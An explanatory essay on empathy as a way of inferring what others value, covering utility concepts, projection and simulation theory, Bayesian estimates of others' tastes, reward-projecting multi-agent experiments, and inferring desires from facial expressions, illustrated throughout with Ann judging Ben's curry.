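# Empathy as a way of inferring what other people value, and its limits across individuals

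## What it means to infer another person's utility

Empathy is one way people judge what someone else values. They rely on it when they choose a present or decide which of two friends needs help more. David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about it in the eighteenth century and called it sympathy. Economists later asked whether anyone can measure another person's satisfaction, and some concluded that nobody can. The observer is the person making the judgement, and the target is the person whose values she tries to infer. Much of the difficulty arises when the target's pleasures and pains differ from the observer's.

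Suppose that Ann, who dislikes hot food, watches Ben eat a very hot curry and wants to know what it is worth to him. He sweats and grimaces, his pulse rises, and he calls the curry delicious and orders a second plate. The sweat and grimace suggest pain, the praise and second order suggest pleasure, and the fast pulse could fit either. Which evidence Ann should trust depends on what "worth to him" means, and it can be defined in more than one way.

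### Choice and experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is a number that represents how a person ranks options, as shown by what she would choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels to the person who has it, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Economists mostly abandoned Bentham's meaning because they held that nobody can observe another person's feelings, and that a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them, so her choices already provide the information.

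Kahneman and colleagues challenge the claim about choices by describing a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock. When he is shocked, he gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten and is again indifferent between the toasters. His decision utilities for them are equal, but his experienced utilities differ greatly. The case is extreme, but they also report that people with normal memories sometimes choose episodes that feel worse.

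Ben remembers his first plate, so his second order is better evidence than the patient's choice of toaster, but it is still a forecast. A food normally becomes less pleasant during a meal and can become unpleasant once a person has had enough, so he may enjoy the second plate less than he expects. Kahneman and colleagues call such an expectation predicted utility, and they distinguish it from both the pleasure of the moment and the later memory of it. Their analysis applies where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard, and they do not hold that pleasure is all that matters.

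### Liking, wanting and approving

*Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018), a proposal for machines that learn human goals, divides preferences more finely into liking, wanting and approving. Liking is experienced pleasure. Wanting is the pull that makes a person seek something out, and it comes closest to decision utility. Approving is reasoned endorsement, or the sense that an act fits one's self-image. Nandi gives an example for each of the eight combinations in which these are present or absent. Some addicts want a drug that they neither enjoy nor approve of. Many people enjoy and approve of a hobby but can rarely bring themselves to start. A runner just before the runner's high wants to continue and approves of doing so, but takes no pleasure in it.

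Nandi concludes that the three are independent, but the examples support only the weaker claim that any of them can occur without the others. They don't show how often that happens, which is the important question for Ann, because if people nearly always like what they want, a second plate is good evidence of pleasure.

Neuroscientists disagree about this. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, defend a theory they first published in 1993, which holds that certain dopamine systems produce wanting for drugs and other rewards, but not the pleasure of consuming them. In some vulnerable people, drugs sensitise these systems for a long time, so wanting grows but liking does not. Berridge and Aldridge (2009), in *Decision Utility, Incentive Salience, and Cue-Triggered "Wanting"*, consider the moments when a sight, sound or smell associated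 with a past reward sets off a sudden urge to pursue it, as a smell from the kitchen might for Ben.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the separation of wanting from liking only "apparent". In his theory, the genes need to specify a goal only once, because its specification as a reward explains both why an animal works to get it and what the animal feels on getting it. If Rolls is right about the normal case, Ann can usually infer liking from wanting. The sensitisation theory does not weaken that inference much at a dinner table, because it concerns what drugs do to some of the people who take them.

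Nandi names observable evidence for each kind of preference: facial expressions, body language or questionnaires for liking, choices for wanting, and stated preferences for approving. By these measures, Ben scores low on liking because he grimaced and high on wanting because he took a second plate. His "delicious" is harder to classify. He may be reporting pleasure, or he may say it because he is proud of the heat he can stand.

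### Rankings, strengths and comparisons

Suppose Ann settles on decision utility. At a minimum, she can try to learn Ben's ranking, say hot curry above mild curry above plain rice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the conditions under which numbers can represent a ranking of finitely many options. Ben must be able to compare any two dishes, and his preferences must be transitive: if he ranks hot curry at least as high as mild, and mild at least as high as rice, he ranks hot curry at least as high as rice. The resulting utilities are ordinal, meaning only their order carries information. The numbers 1, 2 and 300 represent Ben's ranking as well as 1, 2 and 3 do.

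Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so their averages can't be used to choose between gambles. In the entry's example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

To find out how strongly Ben prefers one dish to another, Ann needs a cardinal scale, on which the gaps between the numbers also carry information. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to build one from choices among gambles. Ann offers Ben either the mild curry for certain or a lottery that gives him hot curry with probability *p* and plain rice otherwise. She varies *p* until he does not mind which he gets. Say that this happens at *p* = 0.2. If she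 sets *u*(rice) = 0 and *u*(hot) = 1, then

*u*(mild) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

The mild curry lies a fifth of the way up from rice to hot curry.

Ann chose the 0 and the 1 arbitrarily. She could have given rice 10 and hot curry 60, which would put mild curry at 20. This new scale is *u*′ = 50*u* + 10, and any *u*′ = *au* + *b* with *a* positive would fit Ben's choices equally well. Hot curry scores five times as much as mild on the original scale but three times as much on the new one, so it is meaningless to say that Ben finds it "five times as good". However, the step from mild to hot is four times the step from rice to mild on both scales.

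That comparison of steps corresponds to something Ben would do, as the economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains in general form. The inequality

*u*(hot) − *u*(mild) > *u*(mild) − *u*(rice)

rearranges to

½*u*(hot) + ½*u*(rice) > *u*(mild),

and this holds exactly when Ben would rather toss a coin between hot curry and rice than take the mild curry for certain. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that such numbers merely express a person's attitude to gambling. The worry has some force here. If Ben enjoys a bet for its own sake, he will accept the lottery at a lower *p*, and Ann will overestimate how much the heat matters to him. Harsanyi rejects the objection, but an observer who wants to read intensity of feeling from gambles has to answer it.

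Experienced utility has a less arbitrary zero. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to felt temperature, which has a neutral point between hot and cold. Experience likewise has a neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant. They think observers can use this point with some confidence to compare one person's experiences at different times, and even to compare different people's experiences.

Choices among gambles cannot show whether one person would gain more than another from the same thing. Suppose Ben and Carl both want the last plate, rank the dishes the same way, and make the same choice in every lottery over them. One might still gain more from the plate than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that of two people with identical preferences, one may regard the top option as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot. Even if they agreed about every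 possible option and lottery, one might have more extreme feelings about everything.

Ann therefore has three tasks, each harder than the last. She must find Ben's ranking, find how strong his preferences are relative to one another, and compare their strength with the strength of Carl's. Harsanyi, who thinks people can make such comparisons by relying on the psychological laws they share, shows why the comparison with Carl comes last. If Ann can compare Ben's gains with Carl's, she can use Carl's gains as a common measure for Ben's, so she already has a cardinal scale for Ben.

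### The things called empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Earlier writers had only "sympathy", which Hume used in at least four senses, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*. People have also used "empathy" for several quite different ways in which Ann could judge the curry.

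Ann may share a feeling with Ben, as when he grimaces and she winces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes emotional contagion, in which a person picks up the mood around her and experiences it as her own, from empathy proper, in which she is aware that her feeling is a response to someone else's. In both cases Ann responds to what Ben shows, which looks like pain. Some definitions depend less on the target's actual feelings. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that the observer's feeling fit the other's situation better than her own, so her sadness counts as empathy when she watches a seriously ill child play happily, unaware of his illness. Her sadness may be apt, but it is a poor guide to the child's experienced utility at that moment, which is high.

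Or she may project. How pleasant or unpleasant a given person finds a given thing is her hedonic response to it, and each person has a response function, a rule that takes her from situations to hedonic responses. In projection Ann applies her own response function to Ben's situation. She imagines the curry in her mouth, imagines hating it, and concludes that Ben is suffering. (Simulation theory makes this use of one's own mind as a model central to how people understand one another.)

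In perspective-taking, Ann imagines Ben's situation with Ben's tastes, beliefs and history, as far as she knows them. Kahneman and colleagues mention that people learn to like chili peppers. If Ann knows that Ben has eaten them since childhood, she can try to imagine the burn as welcome, but this is hard because she has never enjoyed it herself.

Finally, she can make the inference without imagining anything. She knows that customers who order a second plate of something usually like it, and she applies the rule to Ben. The Stanford entry describes someone who infers that a woman is sad from her diagnosis of depression and a general knowledge of the illness. The term "cognitive empathy" often covers such inferences, but the entry raises the possibility that the label is misleading, since people associate empathy with knowing from the inside how another person feels.

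Sympathy, by contrast, is concern for another's good. It does not require a matching feeling, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough. A shared feeling also does not guarantee concern, because an observer may be so overwhelmed by another's suffering that she thinks only of her own discomfort. Psychologists call this reaction personal distress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively suggests that it is why the priest and the Levite crossed the road in the parable of the Good Samaritan.

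### Modelling without caring

An argument on the discussion forum LessWrong shows how much the choice of definition matters. Commenting on *Not By Empathy Alone*, a post of extracts from a paper by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, a participant called gwern said that utilitarians had always had other ways to estimate what people value, such as their choices, their willingness to pay and their own reports. He also doubted that he could assess a masochist's utility by empathy. Another participant, Nornagest, thought gwern's objection was better than any in the post. Empathy can guide an observer only as far as she can model other people's hedonic responses, which is limited by how much those responses vary and how much she can imagine.

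A third participant, byrnema, answered that empathy means "determining in any way whatsoever what people value, and how much". By this definition, all of gwern's methods count as empathy. Another commenter pointed out that Ann would then be exercising empathy if she asked an honest friend what he preferred, or if she read a study of a community and assumed that a member was typical without observing him. The commenter thought this concept was useful, but not what native English speakers usually mean by the word.

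To show the difference, byrnema imagined a sociopath who models other people's preferences very well but gives them no weight. This person has empathy by the broad definition, but the other commenter predicted that ordinary speakers would say he lacks it. Nobody in the thread asked any ordinary speakers, but byrnema then looked up a definition that requires a person to "understand and share" another's feelings, and accepted it.

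Suppose the sociopath runs the restaurant. He has watched Ben order for years and knows exactly how much more Ben will pay for the hot curry than for the mild, but he cares about Ben only as a source of income. He has no empathy in the ordinary sense, yet he knows Ben's decision utility far better than Ann does, who winces with Ben and wishes him well. Empathy in the ordinary sense is therefore no measure of how well an observer infers. The broad sense counts every successful method as empathy by definition, so nobody can ask whether empathy does worse than other methods when the target is unlike the observer. That question needs a narrower term that covers shared feeling, projection and perspective-taking but excludes concern and inference from general knowledge.

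Concern still needs an accurate inference about what the other person values to do any good. If Ann projects her own preferences onto Ben, her sympathy will lead her to ask the waiter to take away his second plate.

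## Projection: using one's own responses as a model of someone else's

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith held that nobody directly experiences what another person feels. If our brother is on the rack and we are comfortable, we learn nothing of his agony through our senses, and can form an idea of it only by imagining what we would feel in his position. If Smith is right, Ann can form an idea of how Ben's curry tastes to him only by imagining it in her own mouth, and the resulting sensation is hers.

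Smith wanted to explain pity and fellow-feeling. Philosophers have since turned his idea into simulation theory, an account of how people find out what is in one another's minds. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced its modern form in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman set out a detailed version in *Simulating Minds* (2006). He also used simulation to explain how people compare one another's welfare.

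### Running one's own mind on another's situation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, chooses a move on that basis, and expects the opponent to choose the same one. Her decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that she reaches a decision but does not act on it.

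Goldman's account also applies to the curry. Ann takes in Ben's situation, including the dish, his hunger and the company. She imagines herself in it and reacts with her own pleasure or disgust. If she recognises her reaction as, say, disgust, she then judges that Ben is disgusted.

Throughout the simulation, she has to leave out whatever is true of her but not of him. If she has heard that the prawns are old and Ben hasn't, she has to ignore this when she imagines him eating them, along with her own dislike of hot food. Simulation theorists call this quarantining. Because it takes effort, they expect people to fail at it often and to attribute to others the states they would have had themselves.

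They also think that people begin with no adjustment, so Ann first assumes that Ben feels as she does now. This works well enough when two people are in much the same situation, as they often are when they cooperate or compete. If she notices that his situation differs from hers, she imagines herself in it. Adjusting for the kind of person he is takes more work. The encyclopedia describes someone who wonders how an acquaintance will vote. When she imagines herself in the acquaintance's place, the choice seems obvious. Then she remembers things the acquaintance has said, and how he dresses and eats, and tries to take on the character behind these habits, as an actor would. The person she now imagines voting may choose the other candidate. Gordon thinks people can do this, and argues that an observer can simulate Mr Tees in his situation rather than simulating herself in it.

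According to the main rival account, the theory-theory, people use a largely unconscious set of psychological laws. One such law is that a person who wants something and believes an act will get it will perform that act if nothing interferes. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the theory-theory and simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can work it out from aerodynamics, or she can build and test a model of the plane. In simulation, the observer's own mind is the model, so she needs to know very little about how minds work.

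Simulation also helps people spot exceptions to rules. Ann's rule that people who order a second plate enjoyed the first is a good one, but it fails if Ben has bet a friend that he can finish two. She probably has no rule about bets, but she would spot the exception by imagining herself in his place.

Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is nothing like a bridge but is enough like another person to run a similar process without knowing how it works. The reply seems right, but it means the method depends on the observer being like the target.

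The older inference from analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy traces to Mill, makes this likeness an explicit premise. I reason that a certain kind of behaviour comes from a certain mental state in me, that another person behaves the same way, and that he is psychologically similar to me, so he must be in the same state. A simulator doesn't need the premise about similarity. Defenders of simulation point out that salt needs no knowledge of chemistry to dissolve, and a simulation can likewise succeed without the simulator believing that the two minds are alike. But the simulation also runs when they are not alike, and then Ann gets an answer that feels no different from a correct one.

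Heal thinks simulation works for rational steps between thoughts, such as deciding to call a restaurant because you want sushi and believe the restaurant delivers it, but not for mere causes. To know what a drug will do to your mind, for example, I need information about the drug. The effect of chilli on the tongue is more like the effect of a drug than like the decision to call the restaurant. Once Ann knows that Ben likes the heat, she can simulate his decision to order more spicy food, but by Heal's standard she can't use simulation to find out that he likes it.

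### What projection leaves unchanged

Let *h*ₐ be Ann's response function and *h*ᵦ Ben's, and let *s* be Ben's situation. Ann wants to know *h*ᵦ(*s*), how pleasant the curry is for Ben. Projection gives her *h*ₐ(*s*), how pleasant it would be for her. Her error is

*h*ₐ(*s*) − *h*ᵦ(*s*).

She has imagined Ben's situation but is still using her own responses to predict his. Learning more about the situation does not correct this. If she asks about the recipe, smells the dish and pictures every mouthful, she only gets a better estimate of how much she herself would hate it.

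Imagining that she too grew up eating chillies, as Ben did, does not remove the error either, because she can't work out from her present palate how that childhood would have changed it. She would have to learn that from people who grew up eating them.

*My Empathy Is Rarely Kind*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is a first-person account of projection. Its author, whom commenters call John, writes that he usually feels disgust or disappointment when he puts himself in other people's shoes. One of his examples is a comic video in which a woman complains of relentless pressure in her head. She has a nail in her forehead, but when the man beside her suggests taking it out, she tells him to stop trying to fix things and listen. John writes that in her place he would remove the nail at once, and that he would be disgusted with himself if he behaved as she does. His other example is a college machine-learning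 project on which he did most of the difficult work. His teammates were clever but had not prepared, and in their place he would have watched a lecture course before the semester began.

In both cases John imagines a different situation but keeps his own goals. One commenter replied that imagining being physically in someone else's position is not a very useful form of empathy for an unusual person, who has to take account of the other person's real psychology. The teammates' behaviour was evidence about that psychology, because John predicted that a person in their place would prepare and they didn't. One explanation is that they cared less about the project than he did, in which case his simulation was wrong about how much they valued it.

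Another commenter defended John, arguing that the video portrays the woman as an idiot and that his reaction to her is appropriate. This may be true, but whether his reaction is appropriate is a separate question from whether he understands her. John could understand his teammates perfectly, including how little the project mattered to them, and still think they should have worked harder. His disappointment reflects his own standards, and it would be a mistake only if he took it as a measure of what they felt or wanted.

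### How much weight one's own response deserves

Projection goes wrong whenever two people differ, so it may seem that Ann should ignore her own taste altogether. The philosopher Carl Hempel came close to this view. He allowed that empathy might suggest a hypothesis to a historian but denied that it could justify one, because how I would have acted in a situation does not show how anyone else would.

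Ann's response to the curry is one observation of how people respond to it, so Hempel's view is too strict. People who make a choice tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. Psychologists named this the false consensus effect and treated it as a bias, but in the late 1980s Robyn Dawes and Stephen Hoch pointed out that some of it is good reasoning. Hoch found that many people would have predicted others more accurately if they had projected more.

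Suppose Ann thinks the proportion of people who like very hot curry is equally likely to be anything from none to all. She tastes it and dislikes it. By the standard rule for learning from a sample, which goes back to Laplace, she should now expect two thirds of people to dislike it. Someone who starts from the same ignorance and likes it should expect one third to dislike it. They disagree because each has seen a different sample of one, and neither has made a mistake. If Ann had already asked a hundred people and seventy of them liked the curry, her own dislike should lower her estimate of the proportion who like it only from 69.6 to 68.9 per cent.

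The same reasoning applies to how much Ben likes the curry. Say that people rate dishes from −10 to +10, with 0 neutral. The average rating of the curry is +2, and Ann's is −6. Suppose also that, across many pairs of friends like Ann and Ben, the correlation between one friend's rating and the other's is 0.25, because friends tend to have slightly similar tastes. The best linear guess for Ben starts at the average and moves a quarter of the way towards Ann's rating:

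2 + 0.25 × (−6 − 2) = 2 + 0.25 × (−8) = 0.

Full projection gives −6. Ignoring her own taste would give +2.

The calculation assumes that the ratings of both members of a pair have the same average and variance. If Ben belonged to a group with the same average but twice the standard deviation, Ann would have to multiply the correlation of 0.25 by 2, and her guess would be 2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −2. The correlation also depends on Ann and Ben being friends. If they were strangers picked at random from a population whose average Ann already knew, it would be zero, and her own rating would not help her guess his.

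If the variance of the ratings is 16, the mean squared error over many pairs is 15 for the best linear guess, 16 for an observer who always guesses the average, and 24 for one who always projects fully. In general, the error for full projection is 2 × variance × (1 − correlation), so full projection does worse than ignoring one's own taste whenever the correlation is below 0.5. Even the best linear guess from Ann's rating is only slightly more accurate than guessing the average.

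These figures cover observers of every kind, but projection misleads some more than others. An observer whose own rating is +2 makes no systematic error by projecting, because her rating equals the average. Ann is eight points below the average, so her projections will on average be six points too low. The further an observer's tastes are from the average, the larger her error when she assumes that others share them, which is also the basis of the commenter's warning to John about unusual people.

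If Ann doesn't know the average, her own rating has to do two jobs, since it is evidence about the dish as well as about her friend. Suppose that before tasting it she expects the average rating to be about 0, with a variance of 16 in her uncertainty about it. The weight on her own rating becomes

(16 + 0.25 × 16) / (16 + 16) = 0.625,

and her guess for Ben is 0.625 × (−6) = −3.75. The less she knows about what people in general think of the curry, the closer this weight comes to 1. Full projection is what a rational observer would do if she knew nothing at all about other people's responses, and few adults are in that position.

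### Agents that judge others by their own rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built projection into simulated agents that learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Other researchers had made such agents cooperate by giving each one a social preference, such as a bonus when the others do well or a penalty for being ahead of them. But those agents received one another's rewards as data, and a person can't look up how rewarding an experience was for somebody else.

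Mohamed and colleagues withheld this information. During training, each agent observes what the others perceive, what they do and what happens next, but receives only its own reward. It fits a model *f* to its own experience by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward, then applies *f* unchanged to what happens to the others. In the notation used for Ann and Ben, this is *h*ₐ(*s*). In the main experiments, every agent has the same reward function, so the estimate should be accurate as long as the observer has had similar experiences.

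The agents played three games. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If enough agents pull at once, a door opens, and every agent standing at the door gets 10 points. In Clean Up, agents eat apples for 1 point each, but the apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which earns no points. In Commons Harvest, an orchard grows back only if agents leave some apples uneaten.

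A projecting agent has learned from its own exits that reaching an open door is worth 10, so it can assign the same value to another agent's exit. With five agents, the best projecting agents reached the maximum total of 17 points per episode, as did agents that received the true rewards. Agents with no social preference never learned to pull the lever. In Commons Harvest, projecting agents with a simple benevolent preference earned twice the total return of agents with no social preference, but agents with the true rewards earned even more. The extra apples went almost entirely to one agent.

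In Clean Up, among agents averse to inequality, those that projected harvested more than those that received the true rewards, and their worst-off member got more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards were a hindrance. An agent that has just eaten an apple seems to be ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too, so agents that strongly dislike being ahead stop eating. However, the comparison can't show that projection made the difference, because the projecting agents also had a look-ahead, an estimate of what each of the others would go on to earn, and the agents with the true rewards did not.

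Mohamed and colleagues also ran Clean Up with two of the five agents valuing an apple at 2 instead of 1. Projection now gives wrong answers in both directions. An agent that values apples at 1 undervalues what the other kind gets from eating, and an agent that values them at 2 overvalues it. Cooperation survived. The projecting agents still divided the return more evenly than the agents with the true rewards, at a similar total, and the worst-off agent did better under each of the three social preferences:

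| Social preference | Worst-off agent's return, projected rewards | Worst-off agent's return, true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 101 | 1 |
| Weighing own and others' outcomes | 121 | 16 |
| Aversion to inequality | 224 | 117 |

This does not show that projection is harmless when tastes differ. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so ended with about twice the return, even when every agent received the true rewards. None of the agents acted on the difference in values, so the projecting agents lost nothing by being unable to detect it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a harder test, in which agents that know the true rewards dislike being ahead enough to respond to the gap.

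The test was also mild because all five agents liked apples. If an observer is wrong only about how much someone likes a thing, providing it will still usually help. Ann's error about Ben is worse, because she may be wrong about whether he likes or dislikes something. The equivalent in Clean Up would be an agent that loses by eating apples. A benevolent neighbour that projected its own liking for apples would count every apple this agent ate as a gain, and would clean the river to provide more.

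As a next step, Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it based on what the others do. Ann could do the same by first guessing 0 for Ben, then raising her guess when he orders a second plate.

### Whether concern comes with the model

In these experiments, the reward model estimates how well another agent is doing, and a separate formula, added by the designers, determines how much that matters to the observer. Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, argued in 2023 that in brains the same learning process may produce both the estimate and the concern. An animal that learns to predict reward has to generalise from situations it has met to new ones. Its representation of another animal in pain overlaps with its representation of being in pain itself, so the learned model will assign some of the negative value of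 its own pain to the other animal's. On this view, a basic form of empathy is a side effect of learning and did not have to evolve separately. Evolution could then build on it, for example by turning it into shared happiness for a friend and gloating over an enemy.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, replied that further learning would remove the side effect. When I see Ahmed punched in the stomach, I may briefly think of being punched myself. But no pain arrives, so a learning system that predicts my rewards will come to treat the two cases differently. Byrnes compares this to picking up feta with a fork. I might work out how to do it by remembering how I pick up tofu, but if I like tofu and dislike feta, the memory doesn't make me want to eat the feta, because my brain applies it to using the fork and not to the taste. He adds that people have endured torture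 out of feeling for others, which a passing twinge is far too weak to explain, so he thinks people must also have innate social drives.

One participant in the discussion suggested that the habit might survive in a very social species, because a child who depends on others does better when those others do well. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but started without hesitation once he was old enough.

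Byrnes has the better argument about motivation, at least for a learner that keeps receiving its own rewards. Millidge could reply that the correction is slow or incomplete, but he would then need to explain why such a strong feeling survives it. The accuracy of the inference depends on what corrects the observer's model. Byrnes's learner correctly discovers that Ahmed's pain does not hurt it, but this doesn't teach it how much the punch hurts Ahmed. The agents of Mohamed and colleagues avoid this correction because each trains its reward model only on its own experience, so the model keeps assigning full value to what happens to others. For the same reason, watching other agents cannot teach the model that their tastes are different. If Ann learned about curry only from eating it herself, she could eat with Ben every week for years and still think he was suffering.

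## Reading what someone values from expressed emotion

Ann could correct her guess about Ben by watching his face. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes research showing that toddlers already do this in simple cases. When an adult showed pleasure at a food the child disliked, 18-month-olds worked out that the adult liked it, but 14-month-olds did not. The older children no longer assumed that everyone shared their tastes.

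Ben is harder to read because he grimaces at food he enjoys. To learn anything from his face, Ann needs some idea of how events make him feel and how he expresses those feelings.

### Wanting and expecting

Appraisal theories in psychology hold that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event in light of her goals and beliefs. Gratch and de Melo (2019), in *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making*, list what the person evaluates in most of these theories: whether the event is new, whether it helps or hinders her goals, how certain it is, who caused it, whether she can cope with it, and whether it breaks a social norm. Joy follows an event that helps her goals, and sadness follows one that hinders them. Anger requires that someone else caused the harm and that she has some power to deal with it.

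If emotions arise like this, an observer can reason backwards from the expression to what the person wanted. Psychologists call this reverse appraisal. Gratch and de Melo point out that people may reason this way even if appraisal theory is wrong about where emotions come from, because they only need to believe something like it. The conclusions people draw would then be less trustworthy.

When people judge how someone feels, they consider what that person expected as well as what they wanted. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, review their own experiments, in which participants judged how somebody felt after a gamble. The judgements depended on how much the gambler had won and on how this compared with the gamble's expected value, the average payout over many plays. Participants thought that a shortfall would affect the gambler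 more than a surplus of the same size, and that narrowly missing a bigger prize would make him feel worse. Ong and colleagues note that these beliefs about gamblers closely match established theories of how people respond to their own gains and losses.

Suppose Carl wins £10 in a raffle and smiles. Assume for simplicity that his smile reflects the difference between what the prize is worth to him and what he expected to get, on some scale of value. A difference of 3 would produce the same smile whether he expected nothing and values the prize at 3, or expected something worth 5 and values it at 8. If he values the prize at 8 but expected something worth 10, he will look disappointed even though he still values what he won. An observer who ignores expectations will therefore overestimate how much pessimists value what they get, and underestimate how much optimists do.

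### How much a grimace should count

Bayes' rule shows how to combine these considerations. Let *d* stand for the target's desires, *b* for her beliefs, *o* for the outcome and *x* for her expression. Then

*P*(*d* | *x*, *o*, *b*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *d*, *o*, *b*) × *P*(*d* | *o*, *b*).

The last term is how probable the desires seemed to the observer before she saw the face. The term before it is how probable this face would be if the target had those desires. The sign ∝ means the observer calculates the product for every desire she is considering, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If she doesn't know the target's beliefs either, she can treat each combination of belief and desire as a separate hypothesis.

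An outcome affects the face by way of an emotion, *e*, which the observer can't see. Ong and colleagues therefore break the middle term into two steps and add up over all the emotions the target might be feeling:

*P*(*x* | *d*, *o*, *b*) = Σₑ *P*(*x* | *e*) × *P*(*e* | *d*, *o*, *b*).

Ann can make a mistake at either step. She may be wrong about what someone with Ben's desires would feel, or about how a person with that feeling would look.

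In Ben's case the outcome and his beliefs are settled, since he is eating a very hot curry and knew what he had ordered. Suppose Ann starts with even odds on whether he likes it. Suppose also that people who like the dish grimace 60 per cent of the time, because it burns them too, and that people who dislike it grimace 90 per cent of the time. When Ben grimaces, the probability that he likes the curry is

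(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4.

The grimace has lowered her estimate of the probability that the person likes the dish only from 50 to 40 per cent. A calm face would have raised it to 80 per cent, because people who like the dish keep a calm face 40 per cent of the time and people who dislike it do so only 10 per cent of the time.

But Ann hardly ever grimaces at food she likes. If she assumes from her own case that people who like the curry grimace only 5 per cent of the time, the same sum gives

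(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.05.

Ann is now 95 per cent sure that Ben dislikes it. Her arithmetic is correct and she began with an open mind, but she was wrong about how his feelings show on his face. This is a second kind of projection, and she could make this mistake even if she had stopped using her own tastes to predict what he enjoys.

Watching Ben for longer makes Ann's error worse. If Ben likes the curry and grimaces at six of ten meals, as people who like it typically do, an observer with the right figures becomes 96 per cent sure that he likes it. Treating each meal as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds that he likes it by 0.6/0.9 for every grimace and by 0.4/0.1 for every calm face. Ann multiplies by 0.05/0.9 and 0.95/0.1 instead, and reaches odds of about 4,000 to 1 that he doesn't.

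Neither hypothesis fits Ben, but Ann won't notice this if she only asks which fits better. On her assumptions, someone who likes the curry should almost never grimace. Someone who dislikes it should grimace at about nine meals in ten, and would grimace at six or fewer only about once in 80 runs of ten meals.

Her assumption may be least reliable when feelings are strongest. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that intensely good and intensely bad events sometimes produce such similar faces that observers struggle to tell them apart. Knowing the situation can help. In further gambling experiments, Ong and colleagues showed participants an outcome together with the gambler's face or a remark he made. Participants' judgements followed a Bayesian formula that weights each cue by how well it predicts the emotion. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* starts from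 the same formula but concludes that people combine face and context only to a limited extent, and that some do so more than others.

### What experiments show about observers

Real faces carry some information about taste. North, Todorov and Osherson (2010), in *Inferring the preferences of others from spontaneous, low-emotional facial expressions*, unobtrusively filmed people while they looked at fairly mundane things and reported which they found more appealing. Other participants watched the videos and inferred these choices better than chance for all four kinds of material: the attractiveness of people, the humour of cartoons, the decorative appeal of paintings and the cuteness of animals. Observers' ratings of how expressive the faces were did not predict whose choices they could infer.

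This is direct evidence of accuracy because North and colleagues could check each inference against what the person had reported. But better than chance is a weak standard, and observers had to infer only which things a person preferred, not how strongly. Observers can also be accurate on average while consistently misreading some individuals, as Ann misreads Ben.

Wu and colleagues examined how people infer beliefs and desires from an emotional reaction. Their participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace either wants John to live or wants him to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw Grace's facial expression when she heard the news, and rated each of the four combinations of belief and desire. Fifty-two people did this in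 the first experiment. Two other groups, of 57 and 45 people, provided the inputs to Bayes' rule by rating how plausible each combination was in advance and how well each face fitted it.

Participants worked out what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story. They had much more trouble with what she had believed, and rated the correct combination of desire and belief above all the others in only two versions. A surprised face should have shown them that she had expected something else. A separate group could see the surprise in the same photographs, but the original participants made little use of it. Wu and colleagues suggest that they may have taken it as a sign of stronger happiness or distress.

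In the second experiment, 57 new participants also saw a photograph of Grace anticipating the outcome. If she was happy beforehand and unhappy afterwards, she must have expected a different outcome. With this photograph, participants rated the correct combination highest in all eight versions. The same method would help with Carl's raffle, since his face before the draw is evidence of what he expected.

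Two more experiments made Grace responsible for the outcome. She finds an unlabelled white powder in a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee, believing in some versions that it is sugar and in others that it is poison. Sometimes her action made little sense, for example when she wanted John to live but thought the powder was poison. Participants still inferred her desire correctly, but they assumed she held the belief that would make her action reasonable. Seeing her face both before and after the outcome did not correct this. The mistake was reasonable, since people rarely do something they believe will kill a person they want to live.

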